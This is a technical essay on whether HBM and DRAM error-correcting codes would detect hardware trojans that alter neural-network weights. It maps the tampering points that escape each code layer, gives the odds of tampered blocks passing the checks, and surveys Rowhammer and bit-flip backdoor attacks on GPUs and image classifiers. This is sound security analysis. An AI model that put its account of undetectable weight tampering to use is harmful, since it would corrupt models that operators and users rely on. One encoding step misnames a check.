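# Can error-correcting memory expose hardware trojans that tamper with neural network weights?

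## How weights travel from memory to the processor, and where a trojan could change them

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits alongside its data so that a circuit reading the data back can detect, and often repair, accidental changes. Accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that run large neural networks, use it to protect data that include the model's weights. These stored numbers determine what the network computes. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture that stays dormant or hidden until it acts. A trojan in the right place could change weights while a processor stores them or reads them back. The model file on disk would stay intact and still pass a checksum, but the model would no longer compute what its developers trained it to compute.

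Whether the memory's error checks would expose such a change depends a good deal on where along the path it happens.

### From the file to the arithmetic units

The processor fetches weights from memory in blocks of 32 bytes. Each block is 256 bits, or sixteen weights if each weight takes 16 bits. *RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025) traces this size to the GPU's cache line, the unit in which its caches hold data. In Grok-1, a large model the paper examines, every weight matrix but one exceeds 12 megabytes, so the processor fetches more than 375,000 blocks to read any of those larger matrices.

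The block starts in a file on a drive. *UMLoad* (2026), a study of machines whose processor and GPU share one memory, describes the common loading path. The operating system reads the file into its page cache, which is in the host computer's main memory. The loading program then allocates GPU memory and copies the weights there, sometimes through a staging buffer. In a data-center server, this copy goes to the accelerator's own memory. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) timed the start-up of vLLM, a program for serving language models, and found that loading the weights took only 7 to 10% of the time. Some of its runs read the weights from the drive and others from the copy that Linux had kept in main memory, so a server can hold a weight in both places before the accelerator receives it.

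The weights are loaded into HBM (high-bandwidth memory), a form of DRAM, which is the main working memory of computers. An HBM stack consists of several DRAM dies on top of a base die, connected vertically by through-silicon vias. The stack and the processor sit side by side on a silicon interposer, which carries the wiring between them. In HBM4, the generation standardized in 2025, each stack has 2,048 data wires.

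A memory controller, the circuit that sends reads and writes to memory, handles every block on its way in and out. Yogananda and Li (2026) report in *Beyond Host-Side Control* that in current HBM systems the complete controller is on the processor die, where its error-correction logic encodes the data on each write and checks them on each read. For our block, this logic computes check bits from the 256 data bits, and the controller sends both across the interposer. Circuits inside the DRAM die then compute a second set of check bits, which stay in the die. In HBM4, each 32-byte block has a budget of two bytes for the controller's code and four for the on-die code (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Cerberus*). The bits are stored as tiny charges in a bank, a grid with millions of cells. In HBM2, an older generation, each bank group has four banks, and each channel has two independent halves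 called pseudo-channels (*Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, 2026).

A chip that only runs a trained model writes the weights to memory once and reads them repeatedly, so a trojan on the read path has many more chances to act than one on the write path. But a change made during the write persists until someone loads the model again.

To read the block, the controller first opens a row of cells. Sense amplifiers copy the row, several kilobytes wide, into a buffer, and the bank delivers the 256 bits that the controller requested. A decoder inside the bank group checks these bits against the on-die code and corrects the errors it can. Internal buses then carry the block to the vertical connections, which take it down to the base die, and it crosses the interposer to the controller. The controller's error-correction logic checks the block again, this time against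 the code that the controller wrote. In an ordinary HBM system, no circuit verifies a memory code after this point on the path to the arithmetic units.

The block then passes through the L2 cache, which large parts of the chip share, a smaller L1 cache and the register file before reaching the circuits that multiply and add. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) measured L2 caches of roughly 30 and 60 megabytes on two recent chips. These are far too small to hold a large model, so the chip reads weights from HBM repeatedly. Caching weights saves time. On NVIDIA's H20 accelerator, data already in the nearer half of the L2 cache arrive in about 276 clock cycles, while data from HBM take 530 to 570, according to *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026).

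### Hardware trojans and who could insert one

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, divide a hardware trojan into a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which is its effect on the circuit once active. Attackers choose rare trigger conditions so that an infected chip still passes its functional tests. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which presents a method for finding trojans in chip design code, sorts payloads into those that change what the circuit does, those that leak information, and those that deny service or degrade performance. A trojan that alters weights belongs to the first group. In *Evil from Within* (2023), researchers put such a trojan into a commercial machine-learning accelerator and changed a few model parameters without modifying any software.

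Few companies do all the work on a chip themselves, so many parties could insert a trojan. The chip designer has the most direct access. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, which can include the memory controller, from other firms. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (2020) points out that a rogue at such a supplier could infect the products of every vendor that buys the block. The foundry that manufactures the chip could also insert a trojan. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024) describes the usual "fabless" arrangement, in which the design company outsources fabrication, testing and packaging, and adds that a flaw discovered after fabrication usually cannot be repaired. HBM involves two more parties, the memory maker, which produces the DRAM dies, and the packager, which mounts the stacks and the processor on the interposer.

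Clements and Lao raise the possibility that a government could pressure a foundry or designer into tampering with products bound for other countries. Parties could also collude. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, uses trojan insertion as one of its two cases for grading the severity of threats from colluding adversaries.

Some security work leaves the memory stack off this list. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of attacks on AI accelerators, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) note that some threat models for GPUs treat HBM inside the package as trusted, like the processor, because an outsider can no longer tap or tamper with the wires between them. That assumption is fair for an intruder with a probe, but it doesn't account for a firm that built the stack or an employee of that firm.

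### Four points of tampering

The two encoding steps and the two checks divide the path into four stretches, each labeled with a letter from here on. A trojan's chance of going undetected differs from one stretch to the next.

| Point | What the trojan changes | Parties with access |
|---|---|---|
| A | The data before the controller encodes them on a write | Makers of the host computer's parts; the processor's designer, block suppliers and foundry |
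| B | The stored cells | The memory maker |
| C | The data between the on-die check and the controller's check | The memory maker, the packager, and the processor's makers for the receiving interface |
| D | The data after the controller's check | The processor's designer, block suppliers and foundry |

The table leaves out one part of the path, from the controller's encoder to the encoder in the DRAM die. A change there behaves much like a change at C, because the on-die code matches the altered data but the controller's code does not.

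The border between C and D also depends on where the error-correction logic sits. Yogananda and Li modeled four ways of dividing the controller between the processor and the base die, now that HBM4 base dies are made with processes suited to complex logic. Three of the designs keep the error-correction logic on the processor. The fourth moves the complete controller into the base die, which saves almost 17 square millimeters of processor area per stack and puts the last check inside the memory stack. Point D then includes the whole interposer crossing and any tampering in the base die downstream of the controller.

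### How a code finds an error

A code can reveal errors because it leaves many strings of bits unused. The simplest version adds one check bit to a string and sets it so that the total number of 1s is even. If a single bit flips, the total becomes odd, and a circuit that counts the 1s detects the error. But the count doesn't show which bit flipped, and if a second bit flips, the count is even again and the circuit misses the error.

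In *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, the Bell Laboratories mathematician Richard Hamming (1950) published a way to locate the faulty bit as well. He explained the need for it with the example of two computers built from 8,900 relays, which had two or three relay failures a day. Their built-in checks caught the failures, but each one could stop a computation left running unattended overnight.

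Hamming's small example, now known as the (7,4) code, protects four data bits with three check bits. Number the seven positions from 1 to 7. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even over a group of four positions:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 3 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

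To encode the data 1100, we put 1s in positions 3 and 5 and 0s in positions 6 and 7. Check 1 covers two 1s among its data positions, so position 1 gets a 0. Check 2 covers only the 1 in position 3, so position 2 gets a 1. Check 4 covers only the 1 in position 5, so position 4 also gets a 1. The result, 0111100, is a codeword, meaning data together with check bits that match.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
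|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Codeword for 1100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 5 flipped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positions 5 and 6 flipped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the wrong repair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the bit at position 5 flips in storage, the decoder receives 0111000. Check 1 finds a single 1 in its group and fails, check 2 finds two and passes, and check 3 finds one and fails. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, starting from check 3, gives 101, which is 5 in binary. The decoder flips position 5 back and recovers the codeword. Hamming called this value the checking number, but it is now called the syndrome. A decoder computes it from the received word, and a syndrome of zero means that the decoder detects no error. The syndrome gives the position of the flipped bit because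 Hamming chose the groups to match the binary form of each position, so position 5, or 101, belongs only to checks 1 and 3.

The scheme cannot correct two flips. If positions 5 and 6 both change, the decoder receives 0111010. Checks 1 and 2 fail and check 3 passes, so the syndrome is 011, or 3. The decoder then flips position 3, which was correct, and returns the data 0010. The repair increases the number of wrong data bits from two to three out of four. This is a miscorrection, a wrong repair that leaves bad data marked as good.

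This follows from the distance between codewords, which is the number of positions in which they differ. Any two codewords of the (7,4) code are at least three flips apart, so a string with one flip is still closer to the original codeword than to any other. A string with two flips is always one flip from a wrong codeword, because the 16 codewords and the seven single-flip neighbors of each make up 16 × 8 = 128 strings, which is every string of seven bits. The decoder therefore can't single out any string as an uncorrectable fault.

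To detect double flips, Hamming added an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even, which raises the minimum distance between codewords to four. The codeword for 1100 already has four 1s, so its eighth bit is 0. After the same double flip, the total is still even and the syndrome is still 3. No single flip can produce that combination, so the decoder reports an uncorrectable error instead of miscorrecting the word. Codes that correct any one-bit error and detect any two-bit error are called SEC-DED.

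Memory codes protect longer words, but most of them share the (7,4) code's structure, and a line of algebra covers them all. Kim and colleagues write the received word as y = c + e, where c is the codeword that went into memory and e is a string with a 1 wherever a bit has flipped (1 + 1 counts as 0). Put the checks into a matrix H, one row per check. Every codeword satisfies Hc = 0, so the syndrome is

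s = Hy = Hc + He = He.

The syndrome depends only on which bits flip, not on the weights stored in memory. Flips go undetected when their pattern, e, is itself a codeword. In the example, 0010110 is a codeword, so flipping positions 3, 5 and 6 together turns 0111100 into 0101010 with a syndrome of zero. Kim and colleagues classify both this outcome and miscorrection as silent data corruption, meaning wrong data that no check reports.

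### The question and its two usual answers

The error-correcting codes in HBM and DRAM are meant to catch accidental errors, such as those caused by leaking cells and noisy wires. Would they also expose a trojan designed to change weights?

A common answer is that error correction would expose a trojan that flips stored bits, because the check bits would no longer match, the next read would produce a nonzero syndrome, and the error would be logged. Practical advice is similar for a related threat, Rowhammer, a software attack that flips DRAM bits by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. A notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for research, passes on NVIDIA's guidance for GPUs, which includes enabling the controller's error correction and monitoring corrected and uncorrectable errors. According to the researchers whose work prompted the notice, error correction had stopped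 two earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs.

The other answer is that error correction was never meant to stop an adversary. *Physical Memory Attacks and a Memory Safe Management System for Memory Defense* (2024) describes it as a mature remedy for natural faults that will at best slow a sophisticated attacker. Hamming did list jamming among the uses for codes, but only as a source of noise. The OSG notice also supports this answer. It describes GPUThor, a newer Rowhammer attack that flips too many bits at once for the controller's code to handle on several NVIDIA workstation cards, and warns against treating error correction as a complete defense.

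Both answers rely on Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells and so acts only at point B. Someone who builds a trojan into the hardware can choose among all four points and may know exactly which code protects each one.

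## The error checks built into HBM and DRAM

Current memory protects a block of data with up to three codes, which Kim and colleagues call system ECC, on-die ECC and link ECC. Each code starts and ends at a different place on the data's path, so a trojan can be in a part covered by one code but not the others.

### Three layers of checking

System ECC, the code that the memory controller both writes and checks, is the oldest layer and was for many years the only protection DRAM had. *Error Correction Code (ECC) in DDR Memories* (Sankaranarayanan, 2020) calls it end-to-end protection because it covers the cells and the transfers to and from memory. But the controller checks a block only when a program reads it, so an error made on the way to memory stays in the cells until then.

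DRAM makers added on-die ECC as cells shrank and held less charge. The die computes this code on every write and uses it to check for and correct errors on every read, so a die with a few weak cells can still be usable, which raises the maker's yield. *Improving Memory Reliability by Bounding DRAM Faults* (Criss, Bains and colleagues, 2020) reports that a DDR5 chip sends the controller no signal when it detects or corrects an error. An HBM3 stack does report this to the controller, on every read.

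Link ECC protects a block while it travels between the controller and the memory. The sender, which is the controller on writes and the memory on reads, adds check bits or a parity bit. The receiver tests them on arrival and can request the block again. This catches temporary errors on fast wires and keeps corrupted writes out of the memory cells. The memory doesn't store these bits, so they can't protect the block after it arrives.

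### The codes in HBM3 and HBM4

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM3 standard in January 2022. Its announcement (JEDEC, 2022) lists a symbol-based on-die error-correcting code and real-time error reporting among the new features. According to *Enhancing Die-Stacked DRAM Resilience at Scale*, MIT CSAIL's notice of a talk by AMD's Sudhanva Gurumurthi, HBM4 has the same reliability design, which GPUs and AI accelerators across the industry now use.

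The block of sixteen weights from the previous section fills one HBM3 access. According to *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3* (Murdock, 2022), a pseudo-channel has 32 data wires and two wires for the controller's check bits, and each wire carries eight bits per access. That gives 32 bytes of data and 2 bytes of check bits. HBM2E, the previous generation, had room for 8 check bits with every 64 data bits, like the DDR4 memory in servers. The space for the controller's check bits has therefore fallen from 12.5% to 6.25% of the size of the data.

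The on-die encoder takes all 272 bits, including the controller's check bits, adds 32 check bits of its own, and stores 304. On a read, the decoder in the bank group checks the 304 bits for errors, corrects those it can, removes the 32 on-die check bits, and sends the other 272 to the controller.

This on-die code is a Reed–Solomon code, which works on groups of bits called symbols. It divides the 304 bits into 19 symbols of 16 bits each. Two of these symbols hold check bits, which lets the code repair one damaged symbol, no matter how many of its bits are wrong. This suits DRAM because neighboring cells share drivers and other circuits, so a fault in a shared part can corrupt many adjacent bits at once.

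If the damage reaches two or more symbols, the decoder usually detects that it can't repair the block. The 32-bit syndrome has about 4.3 billion possible values, of which only 19 × 65,535, or about 1.2 million, correspond to damage in a single symbol. Random damage across the block produces one of those values about 0.03% of the time, and the decoder then alters the wrong symbol. Kim and colleagues give a matching figure, with the on-die decoder detecting about 99.97% of uncorrectable errors.

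The stack sends the result to the controller along with the data. Each pseudo-channel has two severity pins, which report one of four outcomes for every read: no error, a single error corrected, multiple errors corrected, or errors left uncorrected. The pins don't indicate which bits were wrong. Kim and colleagues think this is too little information for the controller to use well. They add that the controller is unlikely to get more, because memory makers deliberately hide their dies' internal errors, partly because they worry about how customers judge quality and about their own warranty obligations.

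HBM's link protection is weak. Each transfer has one parity bit for every 32 data wires, sent on its own wire, which adds up to 8 parity bits for the whole block. A parity bit detects an odd number of flipped bits but misses an even number. When Kim and colleagues simulated a faulty strobe, the timing signal that sets when the receiver samples the data wires, HBM4's link parity detected only about half of the errors.

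### Detecting without correcting

The controller can use its two bytes for a SEC-DED code or for a CRC (cyclic redundancy check), a checksum that detects errors but can't correct them. According to Kim and colleagues, most HBM systems use a CRC because it lets far fewer large errors through.

Both codes produce a 16-bit syndrome, which has 65,536 possible values. A controller with a CRC accepts a block only if the syndrome is zero. A controller with a SEC-DED code also accepts the 272 values that point to a single bit, after flipping that bit. Heavy damage produces a more or less random syndrome, so it passes the CRC in about 1 of 65,536 cases and the SEC-DED code in about 273 of 65,536.

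Steffen Buch of the memory maker Micron (Buch, in *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety*, 2023) gives the general formulas. With d data bits and e check bits, the share of multi-bit errors that the code detects is

- 1 − 2^(−e) if the code only detects errors, and
- 1 − (d + e + 1) × 2^(−e) if it also corrects single bits.

For 256 data bits and 16 check bits, these come to 99.998% and 99.583%. Buch also tested both kinds of decoder on four- and five-bit errors. The averages were 99.996% and 99.514%, close to the values from the formulas.

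The disadvantage of a CRC is that the controller can't repair errors. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, a controller with SEC-DED repaired every single-bit error that arose between the bank and the controller, while a controller with a CRC reported all of them as uncorrectable.

NVIDIA seems to have preferred correction. Its notes on memory errors list single-bit error correction as a feature of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) also write in *RangeGuard* that the error-correcting code in the memory controller of the H100, a Hopper chip, corrects single errors. A CRC could still be the more common choice elsewhere, but NVIDIA's choice affects how we read field data. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, uncorrectable HBM3 errors interrupted the job 72 times, or once every 18 hours. Ko and colleagues infer that each of these errors involved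 several bits, since the controller would have corrected a single one. If the H100 used a CRC, one bit flipped on a wire would have been enough to cause such an error.

Ko and colleagues propose another use for the two bytes. The controller sorts each number in the block into a numerical range, gives each range a short label, and computes check bits from the labels alone. On a read, it sorts the numbers again and compares. In their example, a flip in the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit number turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. This moves the number into a different range, so the decoder finds the error and substitutes a typical value from the original range. The code can restore up to 64 damaged bits in a block. The check does not detect changes that leave a number within its range, because such errors do little harm to a neural network when they are random. A trojan that made only small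 changes to weights would therefore escape it.

The newest data-center accelerators from all three large designers use HBM. StorageReview lists 432 GB of HBM4 on AMD's MI455X and 288 GB on NVIDIA's Rubin. AMD's datasheet for the earlier MI355X gives 288 GB of HBM3E, a faster version of HBM3, and heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports HBM3E on both of Google's eighth-generation chips. The on-die code and the link parity therefore come with the memory on all of these chips, but the chip designer chooses the controller's layer of protection. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes that layer as specific to each platform, and AMD's phrase "full-chip ECC memory" does not specify which code its controller uses.

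### How other kinds of memory compare

Other kinds of memory besides HBM also hold weights. Weights usually pass through a server's main memory first, which in recent machines is often DDR5. LPDDR6 is the newest generation of low-power memory, a type that was first developed for mobile devices but also has uses in data centers. GDDR7 is the newest memory for graphics cards. Most of the figures below come from Kim and colleagues. Those for GDDR7 come from Smith and Shilov (2024), *JEDEC Publishes GDDR7 Memory Spec*, and a Micron product brief.

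| | On-die ECC | Link ECC | System ECC | On-die result sent to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3, HBM4 | 32 check bits per 272 bits; corrects one 16-bit symbol | One parity bit per 32 data wires | 16 check bits per 256 bits; CRC or SEC-DED | Severity message on every read |
| DDR5 (server modules) | 8 check bits per 128 bits; corrects one bit | CRC, 8 bits per four data wires | Up to 128 check bits per 512 bits; can rebuild a failed chip | None on a read |
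| LPDDR6 | 16 check bits per 272 bits; SEC-DED | 16 check bits; corrects one bit or only detects | 16 check bits per 256 bits | Fault registers and an alert signal |
| GDDR7 | At least 16 check bits per 256 bits; corrects one bit | 9-bit CRC | No dedicated storage; cards can keep check bits in ordinary memory | Yes, through a reporting protocol |

DDR5 has the strongest system layer because it spreads each block over several chips. A typical server arrangement has eight chips for data and two for check bits, and if a chip fails, the controller can work out its contents from the others. HBM can't do this because the whole block comes from one die. Grunzke (2025) puts DDR5's total storage overhead for this protection at about 31%, with 25% for the extra chips and roughly 6% for the on-die check bits.

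LPDDR6 can reserve space for the controller's check bits in the same memory as the data. Sharma (2026), in *What Makes LPDDR6 a Key Technological Advancement for DRAM Memory Technologies*, describes an optional mode that reserves one sixteenth of each page for metadata, or two bytes for every 32 bytes of data. The memory sends the link's check bits in a slot of the data packet that can instead carry a power-saving signal, so a system may run without the link's check bits.

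JEDEC's example of an on-die code for GDDR7 combines nine bits for correcting a single error with a seven-bit CRC, and detects all two-bit errors and 99.3% of three-bit errors. Graphics memory has no spare chips or wires for the controller's code, so makers of workstation and server cards have kept check bits in ordinary memory for several generations. Smith and Shilov expect this to continue with GDDR7. Sankaranarayanan describes the same method for low-power memory, where the controller has to make extra reads and writes.

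### Faults outside each layer

On-die ECC in HBM covers little beyond the bank group. According to Ko and colleagues, it doesn't cover the lines that gather data from the bank groups, the through-silicon vias, the microbumps (tiny solder joints that connect the dies) or the input and output circuits. Faults in these parts damage a block after the on-die decoder has processed it. On a read, link parity doesn't catch faults in the vias either, because the stack's interface circuits generate the parity after the data have passed through them. Only system ECC covers this part of the path, and its two bytes provide limited protection. When Kim and colleagues flipped two bits there, the HBM4 controller detected every such error but corrected none with either of the two codes.

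Some faults inside the bank are also too large for the on-die code. In HBM3, one driver typically serves 32 bits of an access, so a broken driver can corrupt twice as many bits as the decoder can repair. In the same simulation, HBM4 reported 99.997% of these errors as uncorrectable.

Errors on the write path are harder to deal with because the controller may not find them until the correct data are gone. If a wire garbles a block on its way to the stack and link parity misses the error, the on-die encoder computes check bits for the garbled block. Only the controller's code can then reveal the error, when the controller next reads the block. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a strobe fault on a write to HBM4, link parity caught about half of the errors in time for the controller to send the block again. Later checks caught nearly all the rest as uncorrectable errors, and about 0.001% of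 all errors went undetected. The operator can usually recover lost weights by loading the file again.

### How one layer's repair can mislead another

DDR5's on-die code corrects one flipped bit, but when two bits flip, the decoder can miscorrect and flip a third, as in the (7,4) code. The extra error can then cause the controller's code to miscorrect too. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of a single-error-correcting on-die code combined with a SEC-DED code in the controller. The on-die decoder turned about 45% of double errors into triple errors. In about 55% of those cases, the controller miscorrected the triple error as if it were a single one and passed on wrong data, so roughly a quarter of double errors ended as silent data corruption. Without the on-die code, the controller would have detected any double error in one of its codewords.

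Criss and colleagues at Intel, Microsoft and SK Hynix proposed a way to limit this in DDR5. They focused on cheaper server modules with one check chip instead of two, which cloud companies increasingly prefer. With one check chip, the controller can repair errors in only half of a chip's output. A fault that affects two neighboring wires stays within one half, so the controller can repair it unless the on-die decoder responds by flipping a bit in the other half.

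The solution is to choose a code whose wrong repairs stay close to the original damage. The syndrome is the sum of the columns of H that belong to the flipped bits, and the decoder flips whichever bit has a column equal to that sum. In the version that Kim and colleagues describe, the designer divides the chip's output into regions. All columns in a region start with the same few bits, and each region has a different start. There are then two cases:

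- If an odd number of bits in one region flip, the sum keeps that region's start. Any wrong repair falls in the same region, where the controller can deal with it.
- If an even number flip, the starts cancel to zero. No data column starts with zeros, so a wrong repair can only hit a check bit, which never leaves the chip.

The method doesn't work when the check bits themselves are damaged. Any column of H is a sum of some of the check bits' columns, so faulty check bits can produce any syndrome and lead the decoder to flip a bit anywhere. Criss and colleagues suggest keeping the check bits on separate hardware or making the shared parts sturdier. They also warn that if a chip writes its repairs back to the cells, faulty check bits can cause wrong repairs to accumulate with each write, or each time the chip scrubs its memory (reads through it to repair errors).

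It is not entirely clear how many DDR5 chips confine miscorrections this way. Criss and colleagues present the method as a set of optional features for memory makers, while Kim and colleagues treat it as a DDR5 requirement. The on-die codes in HBM4 and LPDDR6 have no such requirement.

For HBM, the lack of confinement matters less if the controller uses a CRC, because the controller can't repair the block anyway and a few more wrong bits barely change its chance of detecting the damage. Kim and colleagues tested this with two separate single-bit errors in a bank. About 5% of the time, both errors fell in the same symbol and the on-die code repaired them. The system reported nearly all the others as uncorrectable. With SEC-DED in the controller, 0.032% of the errors went undetected, and with a CRC the figure rounded to zero.

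Kim and colleagues propose Cerberus, which replaces the three separate codes with one set of check bits. The controller computes 32 check bits for each block and sends them with the data. The stack tests 16 of them on arrival and requests the block again if they don't match. On a read, the die uses the same 16 to correct a single flipped bit, with a rule that confines miscorrections. The controller then uses all 32 to repair either one damaged 16-bit symbol or two separate flipped bits. All three checks rely on the controller's check bits, since the die no longer computes any.

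In tests with 10 million random errors for each type of fault, Cerberus corrected every one-bit and two-bit error that arose between the bank and the controller. It needs 32 check bits per block, compared with 48 stored in HBM4, and simulated programs ran 0.7% faster on average. So far, the design exists only as a simulation and a synthesized circuit. The reliability results cover only accidental faults, in which each affected bit flips at random.

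### The layers against the four tampering points

The same layouts show which checks lie between a tampering point and the arithmetic units. In the table below, "yes" means that altered bits reach a decoder that could flag them, depending on the pattern of changes. The second row covers the unlettered stretch between the controller's encoder and the die's encoder.

| Where the change happens | On-die ECC | Link ECC | System ECC |
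|---|---|---|---|
| A: before the controller encodes a write | No | No | No |
| Between the controller's encoder and the die's encoder | No | Yes, while the block crosses to the stack | Yes, at the next read |
| B: in the stored cells | Yes | No | Yes, if the on-die decoder hasn't already undone the change |
| C: between the on-die check and the controller's check | No | Only after the stack has generated the parity | Yes |
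| D: after the controller's check | No | No | No |

Link ECC has a gap at point C because it protects data only after the stack computes their parity. A trojan in the interposer wiring would act on data that already have their parity bit. A trojan in the base die, ahead of the interface circuits, would act before the stack computes the parity, so the parity would match the altered data.

Point A also includes the host computer, whose main memory has its own codes. With DDR5, the host's controller could flag weights that change in the page cache, just as the accelerator's controller could for changes at point B. But the host's controller checks the weights when it reads them to copy them to the accelerator. If a trojan changes them after that, the accelerator's controller computes its check bits from the altered weights, and all three layers of HBM detect no error.

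## The case that ECC would expose tampered weights

Weights altered at point B or C, in the cells or between the two checks, reach the controller with check bits that no longer match them. Error correction could detect a trojan through this mismatch, as long as the trojan changes the data but not the check bits.

The case also relies on different companies normally designing the memory and the controller chip. A memory maker that plants a trojan in its own die could interfere with the on-die decoder as well, but the altered block must also get past the controller's decoder.

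### The odds for a randomly replaced block

Suppose a trojan replaces all 32 bytes of a block with random data. The controller accepts the new block as often as it would any heavily damaged block, which is 1 time in 65,536 with a CRC and 273 times in 65,536 (about 0.4%) with SEC-DED. In 272 of those 273 cases, the SEC-DED decoder flips one bit and treats the block as repaired, so the tampering succeeds but can still show up in the count of corrected errors.

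HBM's on-die code accepts about 0.03% of randomly replaced blocks. A block altered in the memory cells passes through both the on-die decoder and the controller's decoder. Their syndromes are independent for random data, so their chances of missing the change multiply. Both decoders fail to report an uncorrectable error in about 1 of 226 million cases if the controller uses a CRC, and in about 1 of 830,000 if it uses SEC-DED. These figures assume that the on-die decoder has not been tampered with, so it is safer to rely on the controller's odds alone.

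To escape entirely, a trojan needs every block it alters to pass.

| Randomly replaced blocks | CRC in the controller | SEC-DED in the controller | On-die code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 3,450 |
| 2 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 12 million |
| 3 | 1 in 280 trillion | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 41 billion |

If a trojan replaced a whole 12-megabyte weight matrix, which spans 375,000 blocks, a CRC would pass about six of the blocks and SEC-DED about 1,560. All the other blocks would produce uncorrectable errors.

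A change in the cells that passes the ECC check once will pass on every read, because its syndrome stays the same. If a trojan at point C made a different random change on each read, each read would be a new chance to detect it.

### Changes small enough to repair

An attacker would more likely change a few weights than overwrite whole blocks. For small changes, the codes often give guarantees.

A 16-bit CRC would catch every change that a trojan at point C could make to a single 16-bit weight, as long as the CRC processes the weight's bits in order. A pattern of changes passes this CRC only if it is a multiple of the CRC's generator, a fixed 17-bit pattern, and no such multiple fits into 16 bits. A SEC-DED decoder would repair a one-bit change and report any two-bit change, but it would let through a small share of the larger ones.

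At point B, the on-die code may undo the change, since it can repair one damaged 16-bit symbol. If the memory maker assigns each 16-bit weight to one symbol, the decoder restores a single altered weight, the stack reports a corrected error, and the controller receives the original weight. If two weights in a block change, the decoder usually reports an uncorrectable error.

A die could instead build each symbol from the bits that two neighboring wires carry over the eight transfers of an access. A 16-bit weight crosses on sixteen wires at once, so it would be spread over eight symbols, and rewriting it could damage all eight. The decoder would then report an uncorrectable error in nearly every case. The altered weight rarely gets past the decoder under either arrangement, but the first arrangement produces only a corrected error, while the second would normally stop the program.

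Some very small changes to weights can do serious harm. The Hacker News (2025) describes OneFlip, an attack from George Mason University that causes unintended behavior in a neural network by flipping a single bit of its weights. Every code described so far would detect or correct one flip.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) needed more flips in *TBT*. They flipped 84 of the 88 million weight bits in ResNet-18, an image classifier. The network then assigned 92% of test images to one chosen class when the images carried a special pattern, and it worked almost normally on images without the pattern. All 84 bits belong to the 512 last-layer weights that feed the chosen class. Each weight is one byte long in this experiment, so if the weights are next to each other in memory, they fill only sixteen blocks, with an average of about five flips per block.

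The method picks bits for their effect on the network, without regard to the memory's error-correcting code, so its flips should pass the code's check about as often as random ones. If they touched all sixteen blocks, the chance of every block passing would be about 1 in 10^38 with SEC-DED and far lower with a CRC. If a block had only one flip, SEC-DED would reverse it and let the block through.

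### Rowhammer as a test

The best evidence on how these codes handle deliberate changes comes from Rowhammer experiments, although the attackers in them are outsiders who can only disturb cells. *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, 2019) describes a common expectation that error correction would reduce Rowhammer to a denial-of-service problem, in which an attacker could crash the machine but not change its data unnoticed. The argument that ECC would expose trojans is the same.

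The Rowhammer attack ECCploit bypassed ECC on servers with DDR3 memory. It needed three bit flips in one word, according to Loeb in *Rowhammer Vulnerability Can Bypass ECC Memory Chips*. Three flips can look like a single flip in another position to a SEC-DED decoder. The researchers first located vulnerable bits one at a time, while ECC was still correcting each flip, and then flipped three together. The process took between 32 minutes and a week.

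Kamadan, Wang and colleagues extended the result to newer server memory in *ECC.fail* (2025). They altered public keys in the memory of DDR4 servers with error correction, and the servers then accepted messages that the original key had not signed. The Hacker News' *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds* (2025) quotes researchers at ETH Zürich who reliably triggered bit flips in SK Hynix DDR5 chips despite their on-die error correction.

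Early evidence suggested that error correction would protect graphics cards. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) hammered four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, with error correction turned off, and produced eight bit flips. A single flip in the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by 56 to 80%. Each of the eight flips was in a different row, so a single-error-correcting code would have repaired them all.

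TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA responded by advising users to enable system ECC on workstation and data-center GPUs from several generations. Hopper and Blackwell cards that have on-die ECC enable it automatically.

Some owners leave system ECC off. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that ECC on cards with GDDR memory reduces speed by up to 10% and capacity by up to 6%, and that two unnamed cloud companies rented out such cards with ECC disabled by default. The controller on those cards would not have detected a changed weight.

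The advice worked until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented a way to hammer GPU memory much harder. The paper compares its flip counts with those of four earlier attacks.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Result with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Repaired |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | Repaired |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Repaired |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Repaired |
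| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 94 uncorrectable errors and 1 silent error in four banks |
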